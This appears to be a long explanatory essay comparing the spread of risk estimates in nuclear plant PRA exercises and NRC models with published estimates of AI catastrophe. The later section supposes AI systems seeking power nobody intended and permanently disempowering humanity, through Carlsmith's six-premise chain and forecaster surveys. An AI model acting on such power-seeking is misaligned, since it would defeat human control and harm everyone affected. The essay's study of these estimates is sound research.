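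Analysts who use the same database can still get different numbers. They have to check that their component boundaries match those in the database and discard events that don't apply to their plant. Countries also differ in which minor faults they report. And many events involve damage that stopped short of failure. Suppose a shared cause stops two generators and damages a third. An analyst who thinks the damage had a 50% chance of causing failure adds 0.5 to the count of triple failures, and one who puts the chance at 10% adds 0.1.

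Analysts still use several methods to turn the records into PRA parameters, and the project's guidance on doing so was in preparation in July 2026. Trial calculations for diesel generators and pumps gave values similar to other published estimates. This is encouraging, though sources that draw on some of the same events should agree somewhat. Outsiders can read the project's published reports, but only the organizations that signed the agreement can access the database.

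### A single prescribed method

The Netherlands has stricter rules for chemical sites. Operators must calculate risk with a prescribed software package, SAFETI-NL, and follow a manual that specifies which accidents to include and what equipment failure rates to assume. These rules remove many of the choices on which the teams in ASSURANCE differed.

For the rupture of a pressurized tank, the highest estimate in ASSURANCE was 26 times the lowest. A rule requiring every team to use the lowest figure would have reduced that ratio to one. But if the highest estimate was correct, every team's estimate would then have been too low by a factor of 26, with no differing estimate to suggest an error.

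Operators and planners still have good reasons to want a fixed method. Similar sites get similar treatment, an operator can't get a lower risk estimate by hiring a different consultant, and officials can check a result by repeating the calculation. These benefits don't depend on the failure frequencies being accurate. However, a fixed method may give misleading results for an unusual plant, because the manual's frequencies come from general experience and may not reflect that plant's equipment or maintenance.

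A prescribed method also leaves some choices to the analyst, who still has to describe the plant. The ASSURANCE teams disagreed even about a pipe's length and hours of use, and two analysts using the same software could disagree in the same way.

### Indirect evidence on the spread

Estimates have often moved closer together within an exercise. The ASSURANCE teams' frequencies for most accidents moved closer after the organizers set common assumptions, and the results of the six consequence codes did the same over three rounds of clarification. In both cases the organizers identified specific misunderstandings and gave everyone the same correction. A team writing an ordinary PRA has no other team's answer to compare with its own, so a standard has to work without that help.

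The predictions in the US simulator study were generally closer together than those at Halden, but the crews, the access to the plant and the analysts' experience also differed. The experienced organizations in DIGMAP worked from 2017 onward, long after the first PRA standards, and their first results still varied enormously. They were modeling digital equipment, for which there was no agreed method. Their results suggest that general good practice can't replace agreement on how to model a new kind of system, but they don't show that standards fail for pumps and valves.

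Published core damage frequencies would not show whether standards, peer review and shared data narrowed the spread. If estimates for similar plants are closer together now than in the 1980s, that could be because the plants became more alike or because analysts copied each other's assumptions. A convincing test would have several teams assess the same plant, require only some of them to meet the standard, and compare the spread within each group before any peer review.

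### The rules in 2026

Meanwhile, all 22 countries that answered a recent OECD survey reported that PRA's role in regulation was growing, according to Dang and colleagues.

In March 2026 the NRC affirmed Part 53, a rule that creates a voluntary new way to license commercial reactors. Campbell (2026) explains in *Navigating Nuclear* that PRA largely plays a supplementary role under the older licensing rules but is central under Part 53. Applicants use PRA to classify safety equipment and to plan for emergencies and security, and they propose their own measures of risk. But the NRC's guide to whether a PRA is acceptable for designs not cooled by ordinary water, *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities*, first came out in 2022, and its August 2026 revision is still for trial use.

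In June, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) also issued a guide that accepts an industry method for evaluating changes to plants licensed under newer, risk-based guidance. In July it proposed much broader reforms, which would let more owners use PRA results when they approve changes to their own plants. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) sets out the limits. A change would have to add less than 5 × 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year to the core damage frequency and leave the total below 10⁻⁴. The limits on the frequency of a large early release of radioactive material are ten times lower. The owner would also have to maintain adequate safety margins and defense in depth (several layers of protection).

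The two teams that differed by a factor of 26 could reach opposite conclusions under this rule. Suppose a change raises each generator's failure probability from 0.02 to 0.022. The first team, which assumes few shared failures and a reliable crew, calculates an increase of 6.4 × 10⁻⁸ per reactor-year, well within the limit. The second calculates 1.4 × 10⁻⁶, nearly three times the limit. Considering only the increase removes any part of the risk that the change doesn't affect, but disagreements about factors that multiply the increase remain.

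The advisory committee acknowledged that relying directly on PRA raises concerns about quality and uncertainty, but judged that decades of recurring peer reviews at operating plants show they "can be mitigated". Peer review can find errors, but in this example neither team has made one that a reviewer could demonstrate. The committee worried more about safety margins and defense in depth, because the draft guidance gives owners few criteria for judging them. It recommended that NRC staff focus their early audits on those judgments.

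The proposal would also divide initiating events by frequency. Those below 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year, after allowing for uncertainty, would generally need no safety assessment. For the categories above that cutoff, the draft guidance uses the upper 95% confidence bound. If the same bound applied at the cutoff, two teams with a best estimate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ could treat the event differently. A team whose upper bound is three times its estimate, or 6 × 10⁻⁷, could leave the event out, while a team whose bound is 15 times its estimate, or 3 × 10⁻⁶, would have to analyze it. Using an upper bound is cautious, but it gives applicants an incentive to claim less uncertainty than they have.

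The NRC's chairman said he was aiming for commissioners to review a final version of the proposal around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The early audits would need experienced staff, and the agency has been losing them. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that those who had left were "the very senior, most experienced folks", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

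## What do regulators gain from running their own risk models?

The NRC's proposed rule would let more owners approve changes to their plants based on their own PRAs. A plant normally has only one such PRA, so if a second team would have calculated an increase in risk 20 times as large, nobody would know. The NRC can look for such differences because it maintains its own risk model of every operating US reactor, called a Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) model.

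### What the SPAR models contain

SPAR began in the early 1980s as two sets of simplified event trees. By 2015 there were 75 models covering 99 reactors, according to NRC's *Status of the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk Models*. Each has event trees and fault trees for its own plant, but all follow the same naming rules and structure, so an analyst can move from one plant's model to another's without learning new conventions. The models also start from the same default data on initiating events, equipment failures and human error. The equipment data are largely the industry averages described in the first section. An analyst can replace a default with a value for a particular plant.

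The fault trees in SPAR models are generally less detailed than those in operators' PRAs, though some SPAR models treat common cause failures and losses of grid power with more sophistication. All the SPAR models cover accidents that start with a failure inside the plant while it is running at full power. In 2015, only 22 of the 75 also covered fires and external hazards such as earthquakes.

When an operator volunteers its results, NRC staff compare the two models' core damage frequencies, the chance of core damage after each type of initiating event, the largest minimal cut sets, and how much each component matters to the total. Comparing only the totals would miss differences that cancel out, as they did between GRS and VTT in DIGMAP. NRC's *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program*, a 2007 staff report, describes reviews of this kind, cut set by cut set, for 52 models.

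### Grading events and inspection findings

The NRC set up its precursor program in 1979 in response to Lewis and colleagues' review of WASH-1400. When an initiating event happens, such as a loss of grid power, analysts use a SPAR model to calculate the probability that it would have led to core damage. When inspectors or operators find broken equipment but nothing else has gone wrong, analysts calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. A result of at least 10⁻⁶ makes the event a precursor, and one of at least 10⁻³ makes it a significant precursor.

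Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counts 165 event reports from US plants in 2024. NRC staff screened out 141 and analyzed the other 24 as potential precursors. The NRC's website has a public database of past precursors.

The NRC also uses SPAR models to grade inspection findings, which concern shortcomings in an operator's performance. On the traditional four-color scale, a finding is green if it raised the core damage frequency by less than 10⁻⁶ per year, white up to 10⁻⁵, yellow up to 10⁻⁴ and red above that. A grade above green usually brings extra inspections, so operators have a reason to dispute it.

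An invented dispute at the small plant from the earlier sections shows how two models can put the same finding in different bands. Generator A passes a test, then fails the next one 28 days later, and inspectors blame poor maintenance. With generator A out of action, the probability that cooling fails rises from 0.0006 to 0.0221. The operator assumes that the fault began halfway between the tests and that the crew fails to start the backup supply one time in 50. It calculates an increase of

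$$0.05\times(0.0221-0.0006)\times0.02\times\frac{14}{365}\approx8.2\times10^{-7},$$

which is green. (The 0.05 is the yearly frequency of losing the grid.) The NRC's analyst changes three assumptions, one after another:

| Assumption | Increase in core damage frequency | Color |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's estimate | 8.2 × 10⁻⁷ | Green |
| The fault lasted all 28 days | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | White |
| The crew also fails one time in 10 | 8.2 × 10⁻⁶ | White |
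| A tenth of generator failures also have a shared cause | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | Yellow |

The last change has such a large effect because generator A has already failed. The chance that generator B fails too rises from 2% to about 12%.

The two sides could find evidence on some of these points. Examining the broken part may show when it failed, and examining generator B may show whether it had the same defect. The crew's reliability is harder to settle. The probability that ten crews would all succeed in a simulator is 82% on the operator's assumption and 35% on the NRC's, so ten successes would be weak evidence for either. But if the fault lasted 28 days and generator B was sound, the finding is white whichever side is right about the crew. The regulator can reach a decision without the two models agreeing, and by comparing them it can find which disagreements affect the color and concentrate on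 those.

In 2026 the NRC changed how it handles such disputes. Staff may now hold a "choice call" with the operator before issuing a preliminary grade, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The operator can ask for the preliminary grade and respond in writing or at a conference, or it can go straight to the final grade. The NRC decides in either case, so the final grade doesn't show whose estimate was more accurate. According to an NRC fact sheet, changes to the grading process will also reduce the number of documented findings of very low significance. This saves work but will probably leave outsiders with fewer cases to examine.

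### Nineteen years of feedwater records

A full set of standardized models lets a regulator compare plants without the differences that come from having a different team analyze each one. Schroeder (2018), in *System Study*, did this for auxiliary feedwater, the kind of system that the European teams had analyzed in the 1980s. He ran the SPAR fault trees for 69 US plants, using industry-wide records of component failures, and calculated the probability that the system fails to start or to keep running for eight hours:

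| Pumps needed | Plants | 5th percentile | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two | 9 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| One of three | 51 | 8.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| One of four or more | 9 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| All plants | 69 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

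The mean for plants with at least four pumps is about one sixteenth of the mean for plants with two. If each pump failed independently one time in 50, two extra pumps would reduce the probability that all of them fail by a factor of 2,500. Shared causes of failure, and parts that all the pumps depend on, probably explain much of the difference between the two reductions.

Schroeder also fed each year's records from 1998 to 2016 into the models and found no statistically significant trend in the system's reliability over the last ten of those years. An operator that claimed its pumps had become much more reliable would therefore have to show why its plant was different. The study can't show which plants maintain their pumps badly, though, because every plant's main result uses the same industry averages.

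These probabilities are still calculated, using fault trees that combine recorded failures of pumps and valves into a figure for the system. If each of the 69 plants had needed the system once a year for 19 years, or about 1,300 times in all, the expected number of system failures at the mean probability of 7.0 × 10⁻⁵ would be 0.09. If the true probability were ten times as high, there would still be a 40% chance of seeing no failures. Also, the largest contributor over eight hours was operators' failure to recover equipment that had stopped, and counts of broken pumps do not show how often operators succeed.

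### Four assessments of one reactor design

Regulators can also compare PRAs that different organizations have made for the same design. The EPR is a pressurized water reactor that draws on French and German experience and has four separate safety trains. Regulators from Finland, France, the UK, the US and China compared PRAs for it in MDEP's *Limited Comparison of EPR™ Probabilistic Safety Assessment (PSA)* (2017). (MDEP, the Multinational Design Evaluation Programme, is a forum in which national regulators share their reviews of new reactors.) They looked at the Flamanville 3 plant in France, Olkiluoto 3 in Finland, and the designs proposed for the UK and the US. The table gives some of the core damage frequencies, in units of 10⁻⁸ per reactor-year:

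| Initiating event | Flamanville 3 | Olkiluoto 3 | UK | US | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of off-site power | 14 | 13 | 15 | 12 | 1.2 |
| Steam generator tube rupture | 1.1 | 2.2 | 0.42 | 2.6 | 6 |
| Loss of cooling chain or heat sink | 8.8 | 1.9 | 12 | 3.6 | 6 |
| Disturbance in the steam and feedwater circuit | 0.46 | 8.4 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 18 |
| All internal events at power | 48 | 48 | 53 | 29 | 1.8 |

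The totals have a standard deviation of only about 0.12 decades, or a factor of about 1.3. But according to MDEP, the estimates for some groups of events differ by a factor of nearly 100.

Risk models can disagree even when their results for a single kind of event nearly match. Flamanville and Olkiluoto have almost the same core damage frequency from losses of off-site power, but about three quarters of it comes from long outages in the Flamanville PRA, while more than four fifths comes from short ones in Olkiluoto's. Olkiluoto's analysts assumed nearly three times as many short outages. They also required the diesel generators to run for 24 hours after every outage, even one of two hours or less, whereas the UK analysts required only two hours after a short outage.

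Some of the differences come from design. Olkiluoto has gas turbines on site as an extra power source, and the Finnish and UK versions have a non-digital backup for their digital controls. Others come from scope. Only Olkiluoto's PRA has a separate entry for accidents during a planned shutdown, and that entry accounts for a quarter of its total. MDEP considered one of the most important reasons to be that the four projects were at different stages of design and licensing.

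Modeling choices also affect the results, and differences in design can't explain some of those choices. The French and Finnish PRAs give frequencies for a medium-sized pipe break that are roughly six to ten times those in the UK and US PRAs, although the four define the range of break sizes somewhat differently. The French and Finnish figures came from French and German studies, and the UK and US figures from a US source. MDEP found no good reason for such a gap, since the data are too coarse to distinguish between versions of the same reactor, but it could not say which source was better. The French and UK PRAs also left out the ventilation systems that cool electrical equipment, although these systems proved important in the two PRAs that included them.

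The regulators could not work out how much of the spread came from design, scope or modeling, because they lacked access to some of the models and supporting calculations. Companies in every country treated part of the information as confidential, and sharing it proved too difficult even among regulators.

MDEP concluded that the agreement on total frequency and main contributors justified reasonable confidence in the PRAs. That seems generous, because the four PRAs could easily share mistakes. The Finnish and French PRAs both started from one completed in 1999, the US PRA drew on the Finnish one, and the UK PRA drew at least partly on the other three.

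Each plant has four main diesel generators and two backup diesels of a different type, and all four PRAs share the assumption that no single cause can disable both types. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of all the main diesels failing is 0.001 and the probability of both backups failing is 0.02. Under the shared assumption, the probability of all six failing is 0.00002. If a tenth of the events that stop the main diesels also stopped the backups, it would be about six times as high. The loss of all six is among the leading causes of core damage in these PRAs, and MDEP recommended a close look at the justification for the assumption, even though nobody disagreed about it.

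### Independence, detail and cost

The same objection applies to SPAR. The NRC's models and the operators' often use the same industry data, so an error in those data would affect both. The models are even more closely connected for fires and external hazards. NRC staff based 18 of the 22 models that covered these hazards in 2015 on older assessments and other existing information, much of it from operators. For the Vogtle plant in Georgia, they extracted the fire model from a larger model the operator had developed.

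According to Idaho National Laboratory, the NRC has also worked with EPRI on the technical issues that most affect the core damage frequencies in both sets of models. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Atomic Speedometers* compares operators' PRAs to speedometers and SPAR models to radar guns. A radar gun is a useful check because it measures speed independently of the car's speedometer. If the NRC and the industry adopt the same method for a disputed issue, the method may well be an improvement, but their later agreement on that issue is weaker evidence that either is right. Recording both results before the change would preserve some of the information from the earlier comparison.

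Another objection is that a standardized model can miss details of a particular plant. In 2006 the NRC's inspector general recommended a formal written process for keeping the models consistent with the plants as built and operated. Staff can add detail when they need it, and in 2015 they modified about 30 models to analyze specific events or findings. That works well for the system under investigation, but it doesn't help if the model is missing an important feature elsewhere in the plant that nobody has thought to check.

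Keeping the models up to date is expensive. The NRC aimed to make significant updates to 10 to 12 models a year, which would cover all 75 in six to eight years. In 2015 limited resources held it to six, a rate at which a full round would take more than 12 years. NRC staff decided in 2007 that assessing the models under the guide for operators' PRAs was neither necessary nor cost-effective. Outside experts helped review two representative models against the PRA standard in 2010 and found their level of detail appropriate for their purpose. But the SPAR models still didn't have to meet the guide's requirements, while operators' PRAs did when used to support a change to a plant's license, so the NRC was checking operators' models with ones that it held to a less demanding standard.

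The DIGMAP teams' experience partly answers all three objections. Porthin and colleagues recommend an independent second model even if it is simplified, and the two smallest DIGMAP models nearly matched a far larger one. A regulator's model can therefore be a useful check even if it is cheap and lacks detail. However, those teams had already agreed on which components could fail together, the issue that had divided them most. A regulator that copies the operator's position on that issue will save little money and lose much of the benefit of a second model. It can safely share the industry's data on pumps and valves more often than the industry's assumptions about shared causes and crews, which together account for a factor of about 27 in the generator dispute.

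## How far apart are estimates of AI catastrophe?

Many published probabilities of AI catastrophe are personal estimates, in which one person weighs the arguments and gives a number. Others are panel forecasts, in which organizers ask many people the same question and report the median. The rarest come from explicit risk models, in which an analyst divides the path to catastrophe into steps, assigns each step a probability and calculates the overall probability, as in a PRA. If two people use the same model, a reader can see which steps they disagree about, which isn't possible when each gives only a final number.

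The closest thing to a benchmark exercise on AI catastrophe started from such a model. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, set out six premises that together lead to catastrophe. Open Philanthropy then invited reviewers to give their own probabilities for each premise.

### Six premises

In Carlsmith's scenario, AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have, and humanity permanently loses control. He supposes that the following happens by 2070:

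1. **Timelines.** It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what power over people would let them do.
2. **Incentives.** There are strong incentives to build such systems.
3. **Alignment difficulty.** It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy.
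4. **High-impact failures.** Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. **Disempowerment.** The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. **Catastrophe.** This loss drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity.

Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so they can be multiplied:

$$0.65\times0.80\times0.40\times0.65\times0.40\times0.95\approx0.05.$$

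Carlsmith called this 5% "highly-unstable", and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. In PRA terms, he had calculated the probability of a single accident sequence. He treated the product as a lower bound because other sequences could also end in catastrophe, for example if someone deploys a dangerous system that doesn't look attractive.

### Twelve reviewers

According to the form that Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, filled in, reviewers had to read the report and answer questions about it, and short answers were fine. Twelve reviewers let Open Philanthropy publish their answers, two of them anonymously. The table gives their probabilities in percent:

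| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85 | – | 95 | 95 for the rest | – | – | >77 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
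| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 |
| Anonymous 1 | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Anonymous 2 | >99 | 50 | – | >80 | <1 | <0.1 | <0.001 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

The highest overall estimate is about four million times the lowest. If the bounds are treated as exact values, the standard deviation is about 2 decades. That figure depends heavily on the two lowest estimates, and the second anonymous reviewer may have misread the last premise. The middle six estimates run from 0.5% to 12%, a factor of 24, which suggests a standard deviation of about 1.3 decades if the logarithms are normally distributed.

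Even this may understate how far the reviewers would have differed without Carlsmith's report, which includes his own probabilities. Aschenbrenner gave the same figures as Carlsmith for three of the six premises. A logarithmic scale also makes disagreement among pessimists look small. Soares and Kokotajlo differ by a factor of only 1.2 on the chance of catastrophe, but Kokotajlo's chance of avoiding it is 1.5 times Soares's.

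### Which premises drive the spread

Because the model multiplies its premises, the logarithm of the total $P$ is the sum of the logarithms of the six probabilities $p_i$. The share of the variance that comes from premise $i$ is therefore

$$s_i=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\log p_i,\ \log P)}{\operatorname{Var}(\log P)},$$

and the six shares add up to one. This calculation works for nine of the reviewers, if Wallace's missing last premise counts as certain. It leaves out Soares and the second anonymous reviewer, whose answers don't fit the chain, and Thorstad, who would dominate the result. Timelines account for 27% of the variance, alignment difficulty for 26%, disempowerment for 23%, high-impact failures for 14% and catastrophe for 10%. Incentives account for only 1%.

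So settling any single dispute would not bring the totals of these nine together. Thorstad's disagreement with Carlsmith is much more concentrated. Carlsmith put alignment difficulty and disempowerment at 40% each, while Thorstad put them at 0.1% and 0.5%. Those two premises make Thorstad's total 32,000 times lower, and the other four lower it by only another factor of seven. Thorstad wanted a stronger positive argument that capable systems would tend to seek power, and he doubted that humanity's loss of power would be permanent.

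Wallace and the first anonymous reviewer both arrived at 2%, for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace thought the necessary AI had only a 10% chance of existing by 2070, but that misaligned systems would almost certainly do enormous damage if companies had reason to deploy them. The anonymous reviewer considered the AI 90% likely but the damage only 10% likely, because they expected people to learn from earlier, smaller failures. If both learned that such AI was about to arrive and changed nothing else, Wallace's estimate would rise to 17% and the other reviewer's to only 2.5%. They therefore disagreed by a factor of seven about the risk once the AI exists, even though their totals matched, much as GRS and VTT matched on the scram signal while disagreeing about software.

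### Does the chain itself bias the answer?

Several reviewers objected to the model as well as to its inputs. Soares and Kokotajlo worried about what critics call the multiple-stage fallacy, the tendency of a long list of premises to push the overall probability down. Someone who never assigns a premise more than 90% can't get above 53% with six premises. Kokotajlo's own probabilities multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%.

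Soares also argued that survival, rather than catastrophe, requires many things to go right, and Lifland made a similar complaint. If the same people used a model that started from survival and listed everything it requires, they would probably give higher estimates of catastrophe, for the same psychological reason.

Carlsmith recognized these problems and tried versions of the argument with fewer premises, or with the premises stated as reasons for hope. He pointed out that a short argument can err in the other direction by hiding how many things must happen. He also warned that people find it hard to assume an earlier premise is true and adjust their probabilities for the later ones accordingly.

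That last error is like an analyst ignoring common cause failures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that alignment difficulty and disempowerment both depend on how competently companies and governments act. In half of possible futures they act badly, and each premise has a 70% chance of being true. In the other half, each has a 10% chance. Each premise then has a 40% chance overall, but both are true 25% of the time, compared with 16% if they were independent. If the earlier premise is true, the later one has a 62.5% chance, and using 40% instead makes the overall estimate too low by more than a third.

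### Superforecasters on the same chain

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same premises to superforecasters, people with an excellent record in short-term forecasting contests. They first answered alone, then debated on a shared platform, where others joined them. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023), Carlsmith's summary of the project, gives the medians of their final forecasts. The last two columns multiply the premises up to each point:

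| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Carlsmith, chain so far | Superforecasters, chain so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 52% | 72% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 21% | 42% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | 14% | 10% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 5.1% | 0.2% |

The two sides nearly agree on the first four premises combined, which give a 10% to 14% chance that power-seeking AI will do more than $1 trillion of damage by 2070. They disagree about whether that damage would grow into a permanent loss of control. Carlsmith's probability for this step is eight times the other side's.

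The last premise adds another factor of 2.4, but Carlsmith considers it largely a question of ethics. Two people could agree on everything that will happen and still disagree about whether a world run by AI systems is a catastrophe. If the superforecasters had used his 95% for that premise, their chain would have ended at 0.5%.

When the superforecasters estimated the whole chain directly, their median was 1%, five times the product of the medians. The two figures can differ without any arithmetical mistake, because the medians of separate steps don't have to multiply to the median of the total. On separate questions, they gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly, AI that matches people at most kinds of work) by 2070 and a 6% chance that it would then cause an existential catastrophe by 2200, which together imply 2.4%. The later deadline explains some of the difference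 from 1%, but the wording of the question probably matters too.

The comparison also exposed ordinary errors in the data. One superforecaster had given two sets of answers under two definitions of "strategic awareness", which distorted the original median. Another superforecaster's entries of 0.01% did not match their written review. Carlsmith worked with Good Judgment to correct both errors.

Carlsmith lowered his estimate only slightly. The superforecasters' written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how much their record on short-term questions should count for long-term ones. He had also expected other thoughtful people to give lower numbers than his. But he acknowledged that higher numbers would have made him more confident, so to be consistent he had to lower his estimate at least somewhat when theirs were lower.

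### One survey, two very different totals

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, by Bates, shows how much an estimate can depend on how an analyst combines people's answers. Bates adapted Carlsmith's chain for an essay contest and surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. He dropped the 2070 deadline, asked people to assume that AGI would exist, and added a step to exclude catastrophes that someone deliberately uses AI to cause.

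Multiplying the average answers gives 18.7%, while the direct estimates averaged 23.2%. Among the 14 respondents who described themselves as at least marginally expert, the figures were 29.6% and 39.1%. Bates suspected that the experts were more worried because worried people are more likely to become experts.

He then replaced the average for each step with a distribution covering the range of people's answers, and got a best estimate of 1.6%, about one twelfth of 18.7%. To see how such a gap can arise, suppose a model has three steps, and for each step, half the respondents say 90% and the other half say 10%. The products of the eight equally likely combinations of answers average 12.5%, but half of them are below 1%.

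Bates concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world. Even if that is true, 1.6% isn't necessarily the right number for a decision. Someone who has to decide how much to spend on precautions without knowing which combination is correct faces a 12.5% chance of catastrophe in this example. The same choice between a mean and a typical value separated the Livermore and EPRI earthquake studies.

The mean depends on whether the same people are pessimistic at every step. If they are, half the respondents in the example get 73% and half get 0.1%, for an average of 36.5%. Pessimism seems to carry over to some extent among Carlsmith's reviewers, since Kokotajlo and Lifland gave probabilities at or above his on every premise.

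### Panels that argued and did not converge

The largest body of panel forecasts comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, brought superforecasters together with experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological risk (*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*). The median expert gave a 6% chance that humanity would go extinct by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave 1%.

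For extinction caused by AI, the medians were:

| By | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 200 | 0.02 points |
| 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% | 37 | 1.1 points |
| 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 8 | 2.6 points |

The ratio between the groups' estimates falls as the deadline moves further away, but the difference in percentage points grows. The groups therefore disagree more about the near future by the first measure and more about the distant future by the second. The difference in percentage points matters more to someone deciding how much to spend on prevention.

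People within each group disagreed even more. Among the 88 superforecasters, the highest estimate for 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. In a group this size, that ratio suggests a standard deviation of about 2.2 orders of magnitude, though a few extreme answers heavily affect this figure.

Some of these tiny numbers may reflect how people express probabilities rather than what they believe. The tournament tested this on members of the public. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when they were asked for a percentage, but one in 30 million when they were asked for odds and given examples of very unlikely events. Experts may be less suggestible, but this change in the question moved the median by a factor of more than a million, which is more than anything found in the plant exercises described so far.

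The institute paid participants for persuasive arguments and for predicting other people's forecasts, but few changed their minds. One participant, commenting on Carlsmith's summary, said that their subgroup had barely argued. If that was common, the lack of convergence is weak evidence about how much serious argument could bring forecasts closer together.

The institute's next study, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, gave participants much more time. It involved two groups of 11, one skeptical and one concerned, that strongly disagreed about the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, and the concerned participants were experts whom Open Philanthropy staff and the effective altruism community recommended. Over eight weeks in the spring of 2023, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median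 concerned participant spent 31.

The concerned group's median was 20% and the skeptics' was 0.12%, and neither group moved substantially toward the other. The organizers chose participants for their disagreement, so the ratio of about 170 doesn't measure how far experts disagree in general. The lack of movement is more informative. The participants had read the background material and had weeks to find a misunderstanding, so confusion probably explains little of the gap.

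The groups also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates. According to the institute's report, they expected the answer to one of the best short-term cruxes to narrow the 20-point gap between them by only about one percentage point.

Simple arithmetic limits how far the skeptics could expect to move. If $C$ is the catastrophe and $E$ is a warning sign, then

$$P(C\mid E)\le\frac{P(C)}{P(E)}.$$

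A skeptic who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.12% and of the warning sign at 5% can't consistently raise his estimate of catastrophe above 2.4% after seeing the sign. Only an event he considers very unlikely could bring his estimate close to 20%. The concerned group could change its estimate more, because the absence of an expected warning sign could lower it a lot.

The groups came much closer on a broader question about the next thousand years. The skeptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause a major fall in population, very low self-reported well-being, or extinction. This suggests that they disagree partly about how soon things could go badly. But the question also covered milder outcomes than the original one, so the longer period may not be the main reason the estimates were closer. Rosenberg (2025) later published the work in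 the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. One wave, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public when they expected AGI, and repeated a question from 2025 about AI's impact on society by 2040. Repeating questions can show whether the groups' forecasts move closer together as AI develops. A later wave, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, and about smaller harmful events.

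### Comparison with the plant exercises

The standard deviations below are rough, and those for ASSURANCE come from the median ratio across its eleven accidents:

| Exercise | Estimates | Highest divided by lowest | Standard deviation, in decades |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIGMAP, scram signal fails | 6 | 2.3 | 0.15 |
| ASSURANCE, common assumptions | 6 | 44 | 0.65 |
| ASSURANCE, first estimates | 6 | 150 | 0.86 |
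| Carlsmith's reviewers | 12 | 4 million | 1.3 to 2.0 |
| Superforecasters, AI extinction by 2100 | 88 | 100 billion | 2.2 |

The AI estimates are clearly further apart, but some of the difference comes from how people produced them. The plant teams were professional analysts with models and failure data, whereas Carlsmith's reviewers were individuals filling in a form. The reviewers were also not a random sample of informed people, and Carlsmith notes that the people he discusses these issues with are heavily selected for being worried about them. The reviews date from 2021 to 2023, when AI progressed rapidly, so later reviewers had evidence that earlier ones lacked.

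Like the teams in the Ispra human reliability exercise, most reviewers gave single numbers without ranges. The published probabilities therefore don't show whether two reviewers at 0.5% and 12% would each have considered the other's figure plausible. If they did, their disagreement would reflect only uncertainty.

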